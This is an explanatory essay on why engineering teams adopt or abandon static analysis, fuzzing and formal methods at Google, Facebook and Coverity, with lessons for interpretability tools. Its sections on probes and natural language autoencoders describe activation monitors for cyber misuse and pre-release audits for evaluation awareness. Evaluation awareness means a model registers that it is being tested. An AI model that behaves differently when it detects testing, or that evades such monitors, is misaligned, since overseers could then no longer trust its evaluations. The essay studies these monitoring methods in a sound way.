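# Why engineering teams adopt or abandon safety analysis tools, and what that implies for interpretability

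## What the tools do and how their use is measured

Safety analysis tools are programs and methods that engineers use to look for faults in a system before those faults do harm. Software engineers use three main kinds. Static analysis checks a program's code for faults without running it. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Formal methods state mathematically what a system must do, then check by proof or exhaustive search that it does. Developers of AI models have begun to use a newer kind, interpretability, which consists of methods for finding out what a trained model represents and computes internally.

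A safety analysis tool can find real faults and still go unused. In 2006, Google began running FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java, over its entire codebase every night. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked through them on the dashboard provided. Google later built static analysis tools that most of its software engineers use every day. Both the earlier and later tools found real bugs, so that ability cannot explain the difference in use.

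### One fault, three methods

Heartbleed, a bug that became public in April 2014, is a convenient example because people have worked out how each method would have dealt with it. The bug was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature to check that a connection was still alive. One computer sent a short message and a number giving its length, and the other sent the message back. The code never checked that the number matched the message. An attacker could send a few bytes, give the length as 65,535, and receive those bytes plus whatever was next to them in the server's memory. The fix took a few lines of code (Wheeler, 2014, *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*).

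A static analyser would report a warning on the line that copies the memory. Many analysers trace data from a "source", such as the network, to a "sink", an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. Here the warning would mean that a length from the network reaches a memory copy without being checked. The analyser needs rules that name the sources, the sinks and the checks that make data safe. Commercial tools come with general rules, so an engineer can run them on existing code at once, but in 2014 those rules mostly missed Heartbleed. Lippert (2014), in *Heartbleed and static analysis*, wrote that Coverity's analyser missed the fault, and Coverity then shipped a new checker for it. Klocwork, a competing analyser, missed it in the normal configuration and caught it after engineers supplied more information about the program. Engineers at GrammaTech, another vendor, had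 left the relevant analysis off because it ran too slowly, and it found Heartbleed once they turned it on for the right part of the code. Wheeler does not count that as a success, because anyone who already knows where the fault is doesn't need a tool to find it.

A fuzzer reports a crash, together with the input that caused it. Ordinary fuzzing missed Heartbleed because reading past the end of a message usually causes no crash. To catch it, an engineer needs a harness, the small program that feeds generated inputs to the code, and an address checker, which stops the program at any illegal memory access. The inputs must include heartbeat messages, some with false lengths. In 2015 the security researcher Hanno Böck showed that a free fuzzer, used with an address checker, could find Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware, though in 2014 that fuzzer was barely known and harder to use. One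 of the two teams that discovered the fault, at the Finnish company Codenomicon, had instead extended its fuzzer to examine the server's replies, where a small request drew a suspiciously large answer. A fuzzer that finds nothing proves little, because even a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, far more than anyone could try.

With formal methods, the engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour, and then tries to prove that the code meets it. The engineer would learn of the fault when the proof failed or, in some systems, from a counterexample, a concrete case that breaks the claim. Wheeler points out that almost any specification would have exposed Heartbleed. The programming language C leaves the effect of an out-of-bounds read undefined, and in most proof systems nobody can prove anything about a program that might perform one.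 Writing a specification without trying to prove that the code met it would not have exposed the fault. A proof covers all inputs that the specification allows, but it takes so much work that engineers mostly apply formal methods to small programs or modules. For example, researchers have proved the correctness of OpenSSL's code for SHA-256, an algorithm that computes fingerprints of data, but that code is only one component of a much larger library.

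### Reading a model's internals

A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers and computes with them to produce new words. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model learned the steps that produce them in training rather than from a programmer, so a reviewer has no readable source code to search for a missing check.

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on labelled examples to detect one property from a model's activations, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers first used probes to learn what information a model holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes later became safety monitors.

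A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. People then try to label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for, but interpreting the results takes a trained researcher.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from those words alone. During training, a description scores well if the reconstruction closely matches the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the method and warns that the descriptions can be wrong.

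A developer might use such methods to monitor traffic, debug training or audit a model before release. Probes suit monitoring because they only read activations that the model already computes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters. It scores every token (word or piece of a word) as the model works, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring. Its researchers have used NLAs to debug an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the NLAs helped them find the training data that caused this. They have also used NLAs in audits before release to look for evaluation awareness,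 meaning that a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Testing with access to a model's internals as well as its outputs is called white-box analysis.

Confirming an interpretability finding is harder than confirming a bug in ordinary software. An engineer can confirm that a server has the Heartbleed bug by sending it a malformed message and checking whether it returns extra contents from its memory. No single test can show whether a description of a model's internal reasoning is right, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in NLA output and try to corroborate them with independent methods.

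### Counting errors

A false positive is a warning about a problem that is not there. In static analysis the line runs between the possible and the impossible: the tool builders behind *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* count a report as true if some run of the program could produce the bug, whether or not it ever happens in practice. A false negative is a real problem that raises no alarm. Two ratios summarise these errors:

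precision = true alarms / all alarms

recall = true alarms / all real problems

If a tool raises ten alarms and eight are correct, its precision is 80%. If the code contains forty faults and the tool finds eight of them, its recall is 20%. Engineers can often improve one at the expense of the other. An analyser that raises no alarm when the evidence is doubtful gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults.

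Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among all the cases checked. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. Then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless records of AI agents at work, and it then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in their test data. Suppose a monitor had a recall of 93% and flagged 5% of harmless conversations, and a developer ran it on 100,000 conversations:

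| Harmful conversations | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,300 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 930 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 4,995 | 2% |

The monitor is the same in every row. In the last row, about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. This is an illustration, not a forecast for the Reflection AI probe. Alfano and colleagues, who work at the company, deliberately chose difficult harmless examples, so ordinary traffic would probably set the probe off less often.

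People who build probes usually use "false positive rate" to mean f, the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. People who build static analysis tools usually mean the share of warnings that are wrong, which is one minus precision. A 5% rate is excellent by the static analysis definition but may be unusable by the probe definition.

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing the right answers, which are often unavailable. Facebook's tool builders note that they can't count undiscovered bugs, and that judging every warning by hand would take too long in a constantly changing codebase. They instead track how many reports engineers act on and how many missed bugs come to light by other means. A related measure is the fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolve. Google's tool builders go further and count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer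 took no positive action in response, even if the warning was correct. Probe builders have the same problem, so Alfano and colleagues had a language model label their training data, and left a passage unlabelled when the model's judgements conflicted.

### Four things people call adoption

A company may buy or build a tool that few or none of its engineers use, so sales figures can overstate use. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) collects figures on CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which support software development from requirements to testing. In one study, nobody was using 70% of the tools and techniques a year after their introduction, and only one group was using another 25%.

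Running automatically is a stronger form of use, and FindBugs ran automatically at Google even while the dashboard went unused. But it is also weak evidence that a tool's results have any effect. According to the summary in *Styler* (2019), a study of 20 popular open-source Java projects found static analysis in the automated build, but some projects had set their tools to print warnings without stopping the build, possibly because of false positives.

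Whether people act on the findings matters more for safety. In software, acting on a finding means fixing the problem. For interpretability, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a useful test in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). A finding should lead to a decision that someone would not otherwise have made, and the decision should serve a purpose outside interpretability research. A finding that leads someone to change a training set or block an account would pass, but one that only improves understanding of the model would not. They argue that much of the field's work has yet to meet this standard.

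Finally, some tools can block work from going ahead. At Google some checks are compiler errors, so the code does not build until the engineer deals with them, and some teams let their own analysers stop a change from entering the codebase. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a probe that cuts off an answer, or an audit finding that holds back a release.

These questions are more separate than sequential. Auditors can run an NLA by hand on a few hundred transcripts and change a training run because of the results, even though the tool never runs automatically and blocks nothing. A check that can block any release may still do little if engineers learn to get around it.

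### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the tools' builders at large firms. They have data that outsiders lack, such as which warnings a developer saw and what happened next, but they also have reasons to present the tools favorably. For example, Sadowski and colleagues write that Google's team counts the issues it gets fixed, surveys developers and uses the results to justify continued investment. A team whose tool nobody wanted has less reason to publish, so failures are probably underreported.

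Size is another source of bias. Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository with one build system, so a small team can fix every existing case of a bug before it turns on a new check. A company with code spread across many repositories cannot easily copy that, and Google's tool builders caution that the trade-offs may be very different in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. Kemerer raised similar doubts about trials of CASE tools. Volunteers for a pilot project tend to like new technology, people often work better when they know someone is measuring them, and staff at one firm may welcome a tool that staff elsewhere resent.

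The problem is worse for interpretability because most methods require a model's weights and activations, which the developers of the strongest models generally don't release. The same company often builds the tool, applies it to its own model and reports how well it worked. Anthropic did this when it used NLAs on Claude, as did Reflection AI when it used its probe on its model Beam.

When a firm moves a tool to a different point in its engineers' work and their response changes, the codebase and most of the people are still the same, so the firm's peculiarities explain less of the result. The teams that built the tools at Google and Facebook both describe their own failed deployments as well as their successful ones, and those comparisons deserve more weight than the teams' totals of bugs fixed.

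## Static analysis at Google and Facebook

Google tried three times to get its engineers to act on FindBugs warnings, and failed each time. FindBugs searches compiled Java programs for code patterns that are usually mistakes. William Pugh of the University of Maryland, who created it with David Hovemeyer, worked on all three attempts with a small Google team called BugBot. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* explains what went wrong.

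### Three attempts with FindBugs

The 2006 dashboard was outside engineers' usual workflow, so they saw the warnings only if they went to look. Those who did had to separate new warnings from old ones, which they found distracting.

BugBot's members then sorted through the new warnings from each night's run by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009 Google also held a "Fixit", a week in which hundreds of engineers worked on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those they reviewed.

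At least 81% of the engineers' reviews said that the code must or should change, according to slides by Pugh (2012). Pugh's explanation for the unfixed warnings is that the thousands of honest coding mistakes FindBugs had found at Google weren't causing problems in production. Google's tool builders agree that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix, and add that a company of Google's size can't keep sorting warnings by hand. Pugh also counts more than 1,500 issues removed within several days, so the figure of 640 may leave out warnings that engineers fixed without a bug report. Even by the higher count, most of the reviewed warnings stayed in the code.

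In the third attempt, BugBot moved the warnings into code review. At Google, a second engineer must approve almost every change before it enters the codebase, and the two discuss it line by line in a web tool. FindBugs ran whenever someone sent a change for review, and its warnings appeared as comments in the discussion. Engineers could suppress false positives and hide low-confidence warnings.

Google dropped these comments in 2011, when it replaced the review tool. Its tool builders say it did so partly because engineers had lost confidence in FindBugs over effective false positives, the warnings that lead to no positive action. They also blame the personal filters, which could show two people different warnings on the same change. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues add in *Tricorder* (2015) that the system couldn't keep up with the codebase, so some results arrived late or out of date.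 In 2014 only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

Google's next system also put warnings in code review, and engineers used it. Showing warnings there was therefore not enough to make FindBugs succeed.

### Error Prone and the clean codebase

During the BugBot experiments, Google's C++ engineers had more success adding checks to their compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They fixed every existing instance of a problem in the codebase before turning on the check for it as an error that stops the build. They had tried warnings, which let the build continue, but developers ignored them.

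The Java team copied this approach in a tool called Error Prone. Its first check detected swapped arguments in calls to `checkNotNull`, a function that stops a program when a value is missing. The correct call, `checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null")`, tests the value `uid` and supplies a message in case it is missing. If the programmer swaps the arguments, the function tests the message, which is always present, so the test always passes.

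Making this an error immediately would have stopped people's builds because of mistakes already in the code, so the Error Prone team first ran the check over the whole codebase and generated a fix for every case. An internal tool called Rosie divided the fixes into small changes that each affected one project, tested them and sent them to the teams that owned the code. The teams eventually approved them all, and the check became an error. When Error Prone's developers surveyed engineers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively.

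Because a compiler check can stop everyone's work, it must meet strict criteria. It must be easy to understand and fix, concern correctness rather than style, and have no effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues also required that it not slow compilation by 5% or more. Checks for many serious faults can't meet this standard because no tool can detect those faults with certainty or fix them mechanically.

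The same surveys help explain the Fixit. Engineers considered 74% of the issues that stopped their builds to be "real problems", compared with 21% of the issues in existing code that they were sent fixes for. Google's tool builders attribute the difference to a "survivor effect", because testing and review usually catch the worst faults before code enters the codebase. The two groups of engineers had quite different experiences, which could also have affected their answers, but the survivor effect fits Pugh's remark about mistakes that caused no trouble in production.

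### Tricorder and the 10% limit

For problems that don't justify stopping a build, Google built Tricorder, a platform that shows warnings from many analysers in code review. The warnings appear in the same place as the old FindBugs comments, but Google is much stricter about which ones it shows. By default, most analysers' results appear only on lines the author has changed. A check must also be understandable, tell the author how to fix the problem, concern something that matters to code quality, and produce fewer than 10% effective false positives. One of Google's tool builders chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it matches the cutoff that Coverity and other companies use.

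Google also removed the personal settings that let engineers hide warnings. In a chapter of its book on software engineering, Google says that complaints about annoying warnings began as soon as those settings were gone. When the team asked about the complaints, it found that the C++ checker had also been running on Objective-C files and giving useless results. The HTML checker was so rarely helpful that the team turned it off. Engineers had been hiding these warnings instead of reporting the faults that caused them. Teams can still choose settings for a whole project, so everyone working on it sees the same results.

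Tricorder's "Not useful" button gives engineers an easy way to complain. Clicking it opens a bug report addressed to the people responsible for the analyser. A reviewer who agrees with a warning can click "Please fix", and reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment. If the warning comes with a suggested fix, the author can apply it from the review tool. Sadowski and colleagues combine these clicks into a single rate:

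not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

An analyser whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its owner has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may switch it off immediately. Google has rarely had to disable an analyser permanently, because owners usually respond. For example, when an analyser for Java documentation was on probation, its owner got the rate below 10%. A new bug then sent the rate up sharply, and the owner found the bug using the click records and bug reports.

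Some complaints were about correct warnings. One Error Prone check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function, and about once a week somebody reported that the check was wrong. The check was right each time, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the programmers were using others. The reports stopped once the team explained this in the warning.

In January 2018 Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and there were about 250 daily clicks on "Not useful". "Not useful" therefore made up about 4.8% of clicks on the two buttons (250 / 5,250). Authors also applied around 3,000 automated fixes a day. Including those lowers the share to about 3% (250 / 8,250), though this may count a warning twice if the reviewer asks for a fix and the author then applies it. Google's book gives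 an overall effective false-positive rate of just below 5%.

These calculations probably understate how many warnings engineers ignore. A warning that someone reads and ignores should count against the analyser, but it produces no click and so does not affect the rate. In an earlier 90-day sample, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, of which fewer than 1% drew a response: 716 received a "Please fix" and 48 a "Not useful". Most of the findings were on unchanged lines and hidden by default, and Google could not measure how many of the others anyone saw. Clicks also miss some warnings that engineers acted on, since many fix a problem before the reviewer sees it, or in their own editor, without clicking anything. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks an imperfect measure of quality but a good signal of "developer annoyance", which seems right.

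Changes in the code are better evidence that Tricorder worked. After it began showing engineers the results of a check for a redundant operation in C++, the number of instances in Google's codebase fell sharply, although nobody forced them to remove any. For other checks from the same analyser, the number of instances either fell or stopped growing.

### Who wrote the checks

Few people at Google knew how to write a FindBugs check, so the BugBot team had to do all the work, and engineers who knew a particular library or language well could not easily contribute.

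Google made checks easier to write instead of training more specialists. Error Prone checks work on the structure of the source code, which most programmers find more familiar than the compiled form that FindBugs reads. With another tool, Refaster, an engineer can create a check by writing an example of the code before and after the desired change. By January 2018, 162 authors had contributed 733 Error Prone checks, and people outside the Tricorder team had contributed 125 of its 146 analysers. In 2015, only two or three people maintained Tricorder itself.

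Contributors often write a check after debugging the same fault in their own code, so they tend to choose problems that take up engineers' time. Google runs the analysers for them, but can disable any that annoy developers, use too much computing power or have an owner who won't fix bugs. This arrangement works best for simple checks, and almost all of Tricorder's analysers examine one function at a time. Facebook had an analyser that could do much more, but its engineers also ignored it at first.

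### Infer in and out of code review

Facebook (now Meta) acquired the analyser Infer in 2013 when it bought Monoidics, a startup founded by academic researchers. Infer uses interprocedural analysis, which lets it find faults that arise from several functions together. In OpenSSL, for instance, it found code that used a value without checking that it existed. The value came from a chain of function calls, and Infer's explanation of the fault had 61 steps.

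At first, Infer ran once a night over Facebook's entire Android codebase. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team had worked to reduce false positives and thought they made up less than 20% of the reports, but developers fixed almost none of the issues.

The team then set Infer to comment on changes in code review. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and its false positive rate stayed the same. In his slides *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, Peter O'Hearn, one of Monoidics' founders, dates this to 2014 and calls it "a stark lesson". When Facebook released Infer's source code in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

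Facebook's developers weren't surprised, and gave the Infer team two explanations. First, a report about old code interrupts what a developer is doing, and recalling how the code works takes time. In code review, the author is already thinking about the change. Second, a comment on a new change goes to the person who just wrote it, but it's hard to find the right person for an old fault because whoever wrote the code may have moved to other work or left the company.

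Infer could comment on changes as developers submitted them only because it was fast enough. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) explains that Infer analyses each function separately and stores a summary of the conditions the function requires to run safely and what will be true afterwards. A nightly run over the whole codebase, which can take more than four hours, produces these summaries. When a developer submits a change, Infer re-analyses only the functions that the change affects and looks up the summaries of the rest. The team aimed for Infer to comment within ten minutes on average. They also began with only a few kinds of fault, such as those behind many of the Android apps' crashes, so that developers could gradually come to trust the tool.

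The trial covered only twenty to thirty issues, but the difference in fix rates between the two report timings is too large to be bad luck. If developers had fixed each issue independently with a probability of 70%, the chance of them fixing two or fewer out of twenty would be less than one in ten million.

A bigger problem is that the nightly reports differed from the review comments in several ways. They covered older code that had already been tested and often used for months, so a remaining fault may be real but rarely matter in practice. The Infer team also had to guess who should receive each issue, whereas in code review the right person was usually obvious, and a reviewer could see whether the author had responded. Nobody randomly assigned issues to one method or the other. A better test would randomly assign each fault in new changes to be reported either during review or a few days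 later.

Google's experience helps separate some of these causes. During the Fixit, engineers set time aside for FindBugs warnings, so interruption was much less of a problem, but they still fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed. This suggests that the age of the code explains much of Infer's result. Google's FindBugs comments appeared during code review and were meant to cover only new problems. They still failed, because engineers didn't want to act on many of them. To succeed, Infer probably needed both its place in code review and its fairly low false positive rate.

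O'Hearn (2016) argues that fix rate deserves more attention than the traditional false positive rate as a measure of an analyser's value. Infer, for example, had the same false positive rate in a deployment that failed and one that succeeded. But a team could also raise its fix rate by reporting only trivial problems that take seconds to fix, so the rate means little without some idea of how serious the faults are.

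### Zoncolan's dashboard for security engineers

Facebook built another analyser, Zoncolan, to find security and privacy faults in the code behind its website. One fault was in a form for adding a member to a group. If an attacker supplied a piece of a web address in place of the member's ID, submitting the form could delete the user's account. Zoncolan finds faults like this by tracing untrusted data from where it enters the code (the source) to where it could do harm (the sink). To choose what Zoncolan should look for, its developers took a list of serious past security bugs and asked how static analysis could have caught each one.

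Facebook's security engineers see every Zoncolan alarm in the existing code on a dashboard, which they can filter by project or type of fault. Unlike the engineers who ignored Google's FindBugs dashboard, they use it, because looking for security faults is their job. When they find a real fault, they file a task for the team that owns the code and explain how to fix it. They file false alarms as tasks for Zoncolan's developers, who try to make the analysis more precise.

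Other engineers see much less. Zoncolan also checks every new change, but only for about a third of its fault categories. It sends many of the resulting alarms to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to block the change. Only the most reliable categories produce automatic comments that the change's author sees directly. Alarms too doubtful for either route still appear on the dashboard, so the tool reduces noise for most engineers without discarding possible faults.

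Facebook's tool builders say they tolerate more false positives where a missed fault could affect security or privacy, and according to Google's book, reviewers may accept a much higher rate for critical security problems. Facebook gives no false positive rate for Zoncolan, so the evidence for this tolerance comes mostly from how the company uses the tool. About 80% of Zoncolan's reports lead to action, but on the dashboard an action can mean that a security engineer filed a task, so this figure isn't comparable with Infer's fix rate.

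Zoncolan detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or the bug bounty programme. Over six months, engineers acted on 211 severe issues it found in new changes during code review and 122 it found in existing code, even though it checked existing code for more categories of issue.

### RacerD and the abandoned proof

The Infer team began work in early 2016 on a tool for a different kind of fault, the data race. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. The result can depend on small differences in timing, which makes these faults hard to reproduce and debug. The team wanted to prove that programs had no data races, and expected to launch the tool in about a year.

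After ten months, engineers working on Facebook's News Feed for Android heard about the project and asked for help. They were about to convert part of the app to do several things at once, using hundreds of classes (units of Java code) that had been written to run one step at a time. They needed an analyser soon, and it had to follow chains of calls between classes, because a tool that looked at one function at a time would miss most of the races.

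The team gave up on the proof and built a simpler analyser, RacerD. It had to be fast and produce reports that engineers could act on, and it could miss some races as long as it didn't miss many in the app's own code. The researchers did prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races. This theorem is about the warnings engineers receive, whereas the one they had planned was about the races that remain.

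Engineers made over 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD in the year to March 2018. During that year, nobody observed it miss an Android data race, except because of three implementation errors. Benjamin Jaeger, an Android engineer at Facebook, said that converting News Feed would not have been tenable without Infer. RacerD's fix rate was about 50%, lower than Infer's usual rate, but developers told the team they appreciated the reports because concurrency faults are difficult to debug. Google's 10% limit would have excluded RacerD if applied strictly to every warning that leads to no action.

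### Whether deep analysis pays

As of January 2018, Google did not consider it a priority to run analyses as complex as Infer's across its codebase. Its tool builders thought this was technically feasible, but that the infrastructure would cost too much. They would also have had to reduce the false positives of many research tools dramatically, and they still had plenty of simple checks to add. A simple check takes little effort to try, but a team has to invest heavily in a complex one just to learn whether it is worth having.

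Facebook's tool builders call Google's reasons "entirely logical" but came to a different conclusion. In 2017 they looked at the bugs their engineers had fixed. For some categories, including data races, security issues and uses of missing values, more than half of the fixes were for bugs that involved several functions, which an analyser that examined one function at a time would have missed.

This is good evidence that deep analysis finds faults that engineers want to fix. It doesn't show that Google was wrong, because it covers selected categories and doesn't account for the effort required. Facebook might have prevented more faults if the same people had written simple checks instead.

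The two companies also differed in how hard it was to adopt an analyser and to correct the faults it missed. Facebook had bought a working analyser along with the people who built it. Its mobile apps had tens of millions of lines of code, and its website had over 100 million. Google had about two billion, and in principle any of that code could become part of any program. Faults in Facebook's mobile apps are also hard to correct after release, because the company can't make people install the new version. Google's engineers mostly write software for the company's own servers, where they can replace a faulty release fairly easily.

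### Static analysis and AI-written fixes in 2025 and 2026

Tricorder's detailed figures are from 2018 and may not describe what Google runs today. Facebook kept investing in deep analysis. When the teams behind Infer and Zoncolan won an award from the IEEE Computer Society, Facebook (2021) said it had spent nearly a decade refining such systems. More recently, Meta has used static analysis to check AI-written code.

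*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent at Meta that tries to repair code when a test fails. After each edit, static analysis tools check the code and report any errors to the agent. On a benchmark of 123 real test failures, the agent solved 28.5% without feedback and 34.1% with feedback from static analysis, a difference of about seven failures. Feedback from running the tests raised the rate more, to 43.9%. With both kinds of feedback the rate was 42.3%, but the agent ran into fewer errors while working. The agent used Llama models, and newer models would probably solve more.

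A human engineer reviews each of the AI agent's repairs before it enters Meta's codebase. Over three months of real use, engineers reviewed 80% of the repairs and accepted about a quarter of the total. The agent can respond to a warning without the context-switching problem that Infer's developers encountered, but the problem returns when a person has to judge the repair. Some engineers said it was hard to find an expert to review the agent's changes.

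Meta's two randomised trials of a related system provide better evidence about placement than the original Infer comparison. The system drafts a code change when a human reviewer asks for one. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews took over 5% longer when everyone could see the drafts, because reviewers were stopping to check them. Meta then collapsed the drafts for reviewers and showed them only to code authors. In the second trial, reviews took no longer than they did without the drafts. Code authors eventually applied 19.7% of the drafts for comments that called for a change. Google has a production system for the same task.

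Meta also uses AI to prevent faults that an analyser might otherwise have to find. Meta (2026) describes software frameworks that make the secure way of using Android's functions the easiest, and generative AI that moves existing code to those frameworks. This migration resembles the clean-up before an Error Prone check, except that the correct fix may depend on what the programmer intended. According to a Meta engineering article reposted on Enggist, inferring that intent by tracing data through the program would have been "a large undertaking", so Meta had AI read variable names and comments instead.

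AI tools may eventually replace some deep analysis. *RepoAudit* (2025) presents an AI agent that looks for faults in whole projects and compares it with Infer. Infer needs code that compiles. Thirteen of the projects compiled, and Infer crashed on five of them. On the other eight, it reported seven real faults and two false ones, but none of the memory leaks or uses of already released memory that the agent had found. The developers of the competing tool ran this comparison, and they tested Infer on unfamiliar projects without the years of adjustment it had at Facebook.

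AI might also reduce the false alarms of an ordinary analyser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests this on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When AI models made the final decision about which warnings to dismiss, every model dismissed some real bugs. The researchers then had the models only gather the relevant code and set up the conditions for a more precise static analysis, and let that analysis decide. This removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 bugs. Precision rose from 20% to between 33% and 41%. A security engineer might welcome that improvement, but the precision is still far below the 90% that Google requires for warnings in code review.

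## Why developers dismiss correct warnings

Unlike Google and Facebook, which built analysers for their own engineers, Coverity sold its static analyser to outside customers. The company grew out of an academic research project and began selling the tool in 2002. By December 2009 it had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code between them. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what Coverity's staff learned from these customers, including how often people rejected correct warnings.

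### Arguments in the sales meeting

Coverity usually offered a trial before a sale. A salesperson and an engineer visited the customer, ran the tool on the customer's code in the morning and presented the results that afternoon. They had never seen the code, which could run to millions of lines, and had no time to pick out the best warnings. The engineer had to explain any warning that someone in the room asked about.

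Some programmers insisted that obvious errors were fine. When the tool reported code that wrote just past the end of an array, one claimed incorrectly that the C standard allows this and, after a heated argument, said, "We'll have to agree to disagree." Another defended code that used memory after releasing it, arguing that the program hadn't requested any new memory in between.

Mistakes this bad were unusual. More often, people didn't understand a report and called it a false positive instead of looking into it. Coverity's founders had rarely faced this problem as researchers, when they were their tool's main users. They found that arguing with customers lost sales, so they tried to bring many of the customer's staff into sales meetings, hoping that a respected colleague would recognise the fault and say so.

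Other people agreed that a fault was real but didn't care. At many trials, people shrugged at a serious memory error in important code and said, "Oh, it'll crash. We'll get a call." Bessey and colleagues think developers often don't care about bugs that cause them no pain. A clearer warning would not have helped, because these people already understood the warning.

### How trust runs down

In Coverity's experience, when more than 30% of a tool's warnings are false, people start to ignore it and real bugs get lost among the false warnings. The company aimed for less than 20% in its established checkers, and usually chose to miss some bugs rather than report more false positives. Google sets a stricter limit of 10%, and also counts correct warnings that nobody acts on.

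The first few reports matter most. Bessey and colleagues tentatively suggest that people will dismiss a tool if its first three reports are false positives. If 20% of warnings were false and came in random order, the first three would all be false in 0.8% of trials, or about six of 700. At 30%, it would be 2.7%, or about 19. The real risk is probably higher because false positives tend to cluster. For example, an analyser that misreads a customer's usual way of writing loops will do so throughout that customer's code.

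Correct warnings can also damage trust. A programmer who doesn't understand a complicated but correct warning may label it false, trust the tool less, and so be more likely to label the next complicated warning false too. If a tool produces 100 warnings, of which 15 are false, and its users misjudge 20 of the 85 correct ones, they will think that 35% are false. That is above Coverity's danger level, although the true rate of 15% is comfortably within its target. Coverity's founders once hoped to eliminate false positives through better technology, but they gave up on the idea because of this feedback loop.

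Bessey and colleagues give no data on how often customers mislabelled correct warnings, and as vendors, they had a reason to blame their customers' understanding. But engineers at Google also kept reporting correct warnings from a text-formatting check as wrong until the team rewrote the message.

### Checkers that worked but were hard to explain

For many years Coverity left out checkers for concurrency errors, such as data races, because the errors were hard to explain to many users, even though finding them was "not too difficult". To confirm a warning, a user has to repeat the tool's analysis in their head, and each extra step is another chance to get lost or to decide that the sequence of events is implausible. Bessey and colleagues therefore often preferred errors that took little analysis to find.

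Users don't have to understand the analysis that removes false positives, because they never see the warnings it removes. Coverity made this analysis far more sophisticated than it had been in the original research tool, even as it dropped some of that tool's checkers.

Facebook's engineers welcomed RacerD's concurrency warnings, but they had asked for help with a conversion they knew was risky. Coverity had to explain such faults to people who hadn't asked about them and might not have known their code had a problem.

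### Churn and the manager's bonus

Coverity's customers wanted the same results from one run to the next, even if they had changed their code and upgraded the tool. They sometimes objected to new warnings, and always objected when the tool stopped reporting bugs they had already inspected. Coverity called the change in results between versions "churn" and tried to keep it below 5% per release. This limit ruled out many improvements to the analysis. The company also banned randomised methods and discouraged time limits, since either can make results vary between runs.

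Microsoft developers surveyed for *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) stressed that an analyser should be deterministic. If its warnings change from run to run, a developer can't easily tell whether a fix has worked.

Managers had a different reason. Bessey and colleagues tell of a company where version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors. Over time, its programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. Then the company upgraded to version 3.6:

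| | Errors outstanding |
|---|---|
| Version 2.4, at first | 2,400 |
| Version 2.4, after the fixes | 1,200 |
| Version 3.6, after the upgrade | 3,600 |

The manager was furious that Coverity had "undone" the team's work and had missed so many errors the first time. If the code was otherwise unchanged and the new version still reported the 1,200 unfixed errors, the other 2,400 it reported had been there all along. The code was better than when the company started, but the number on the manager's chart had tripled to 3,600. For a fair comparison, the company could have run version 3.6 on the old code too. If it had also caught the errors the team later fixed, it would have reported 4,800, and the chart would have shown a 25% fall.

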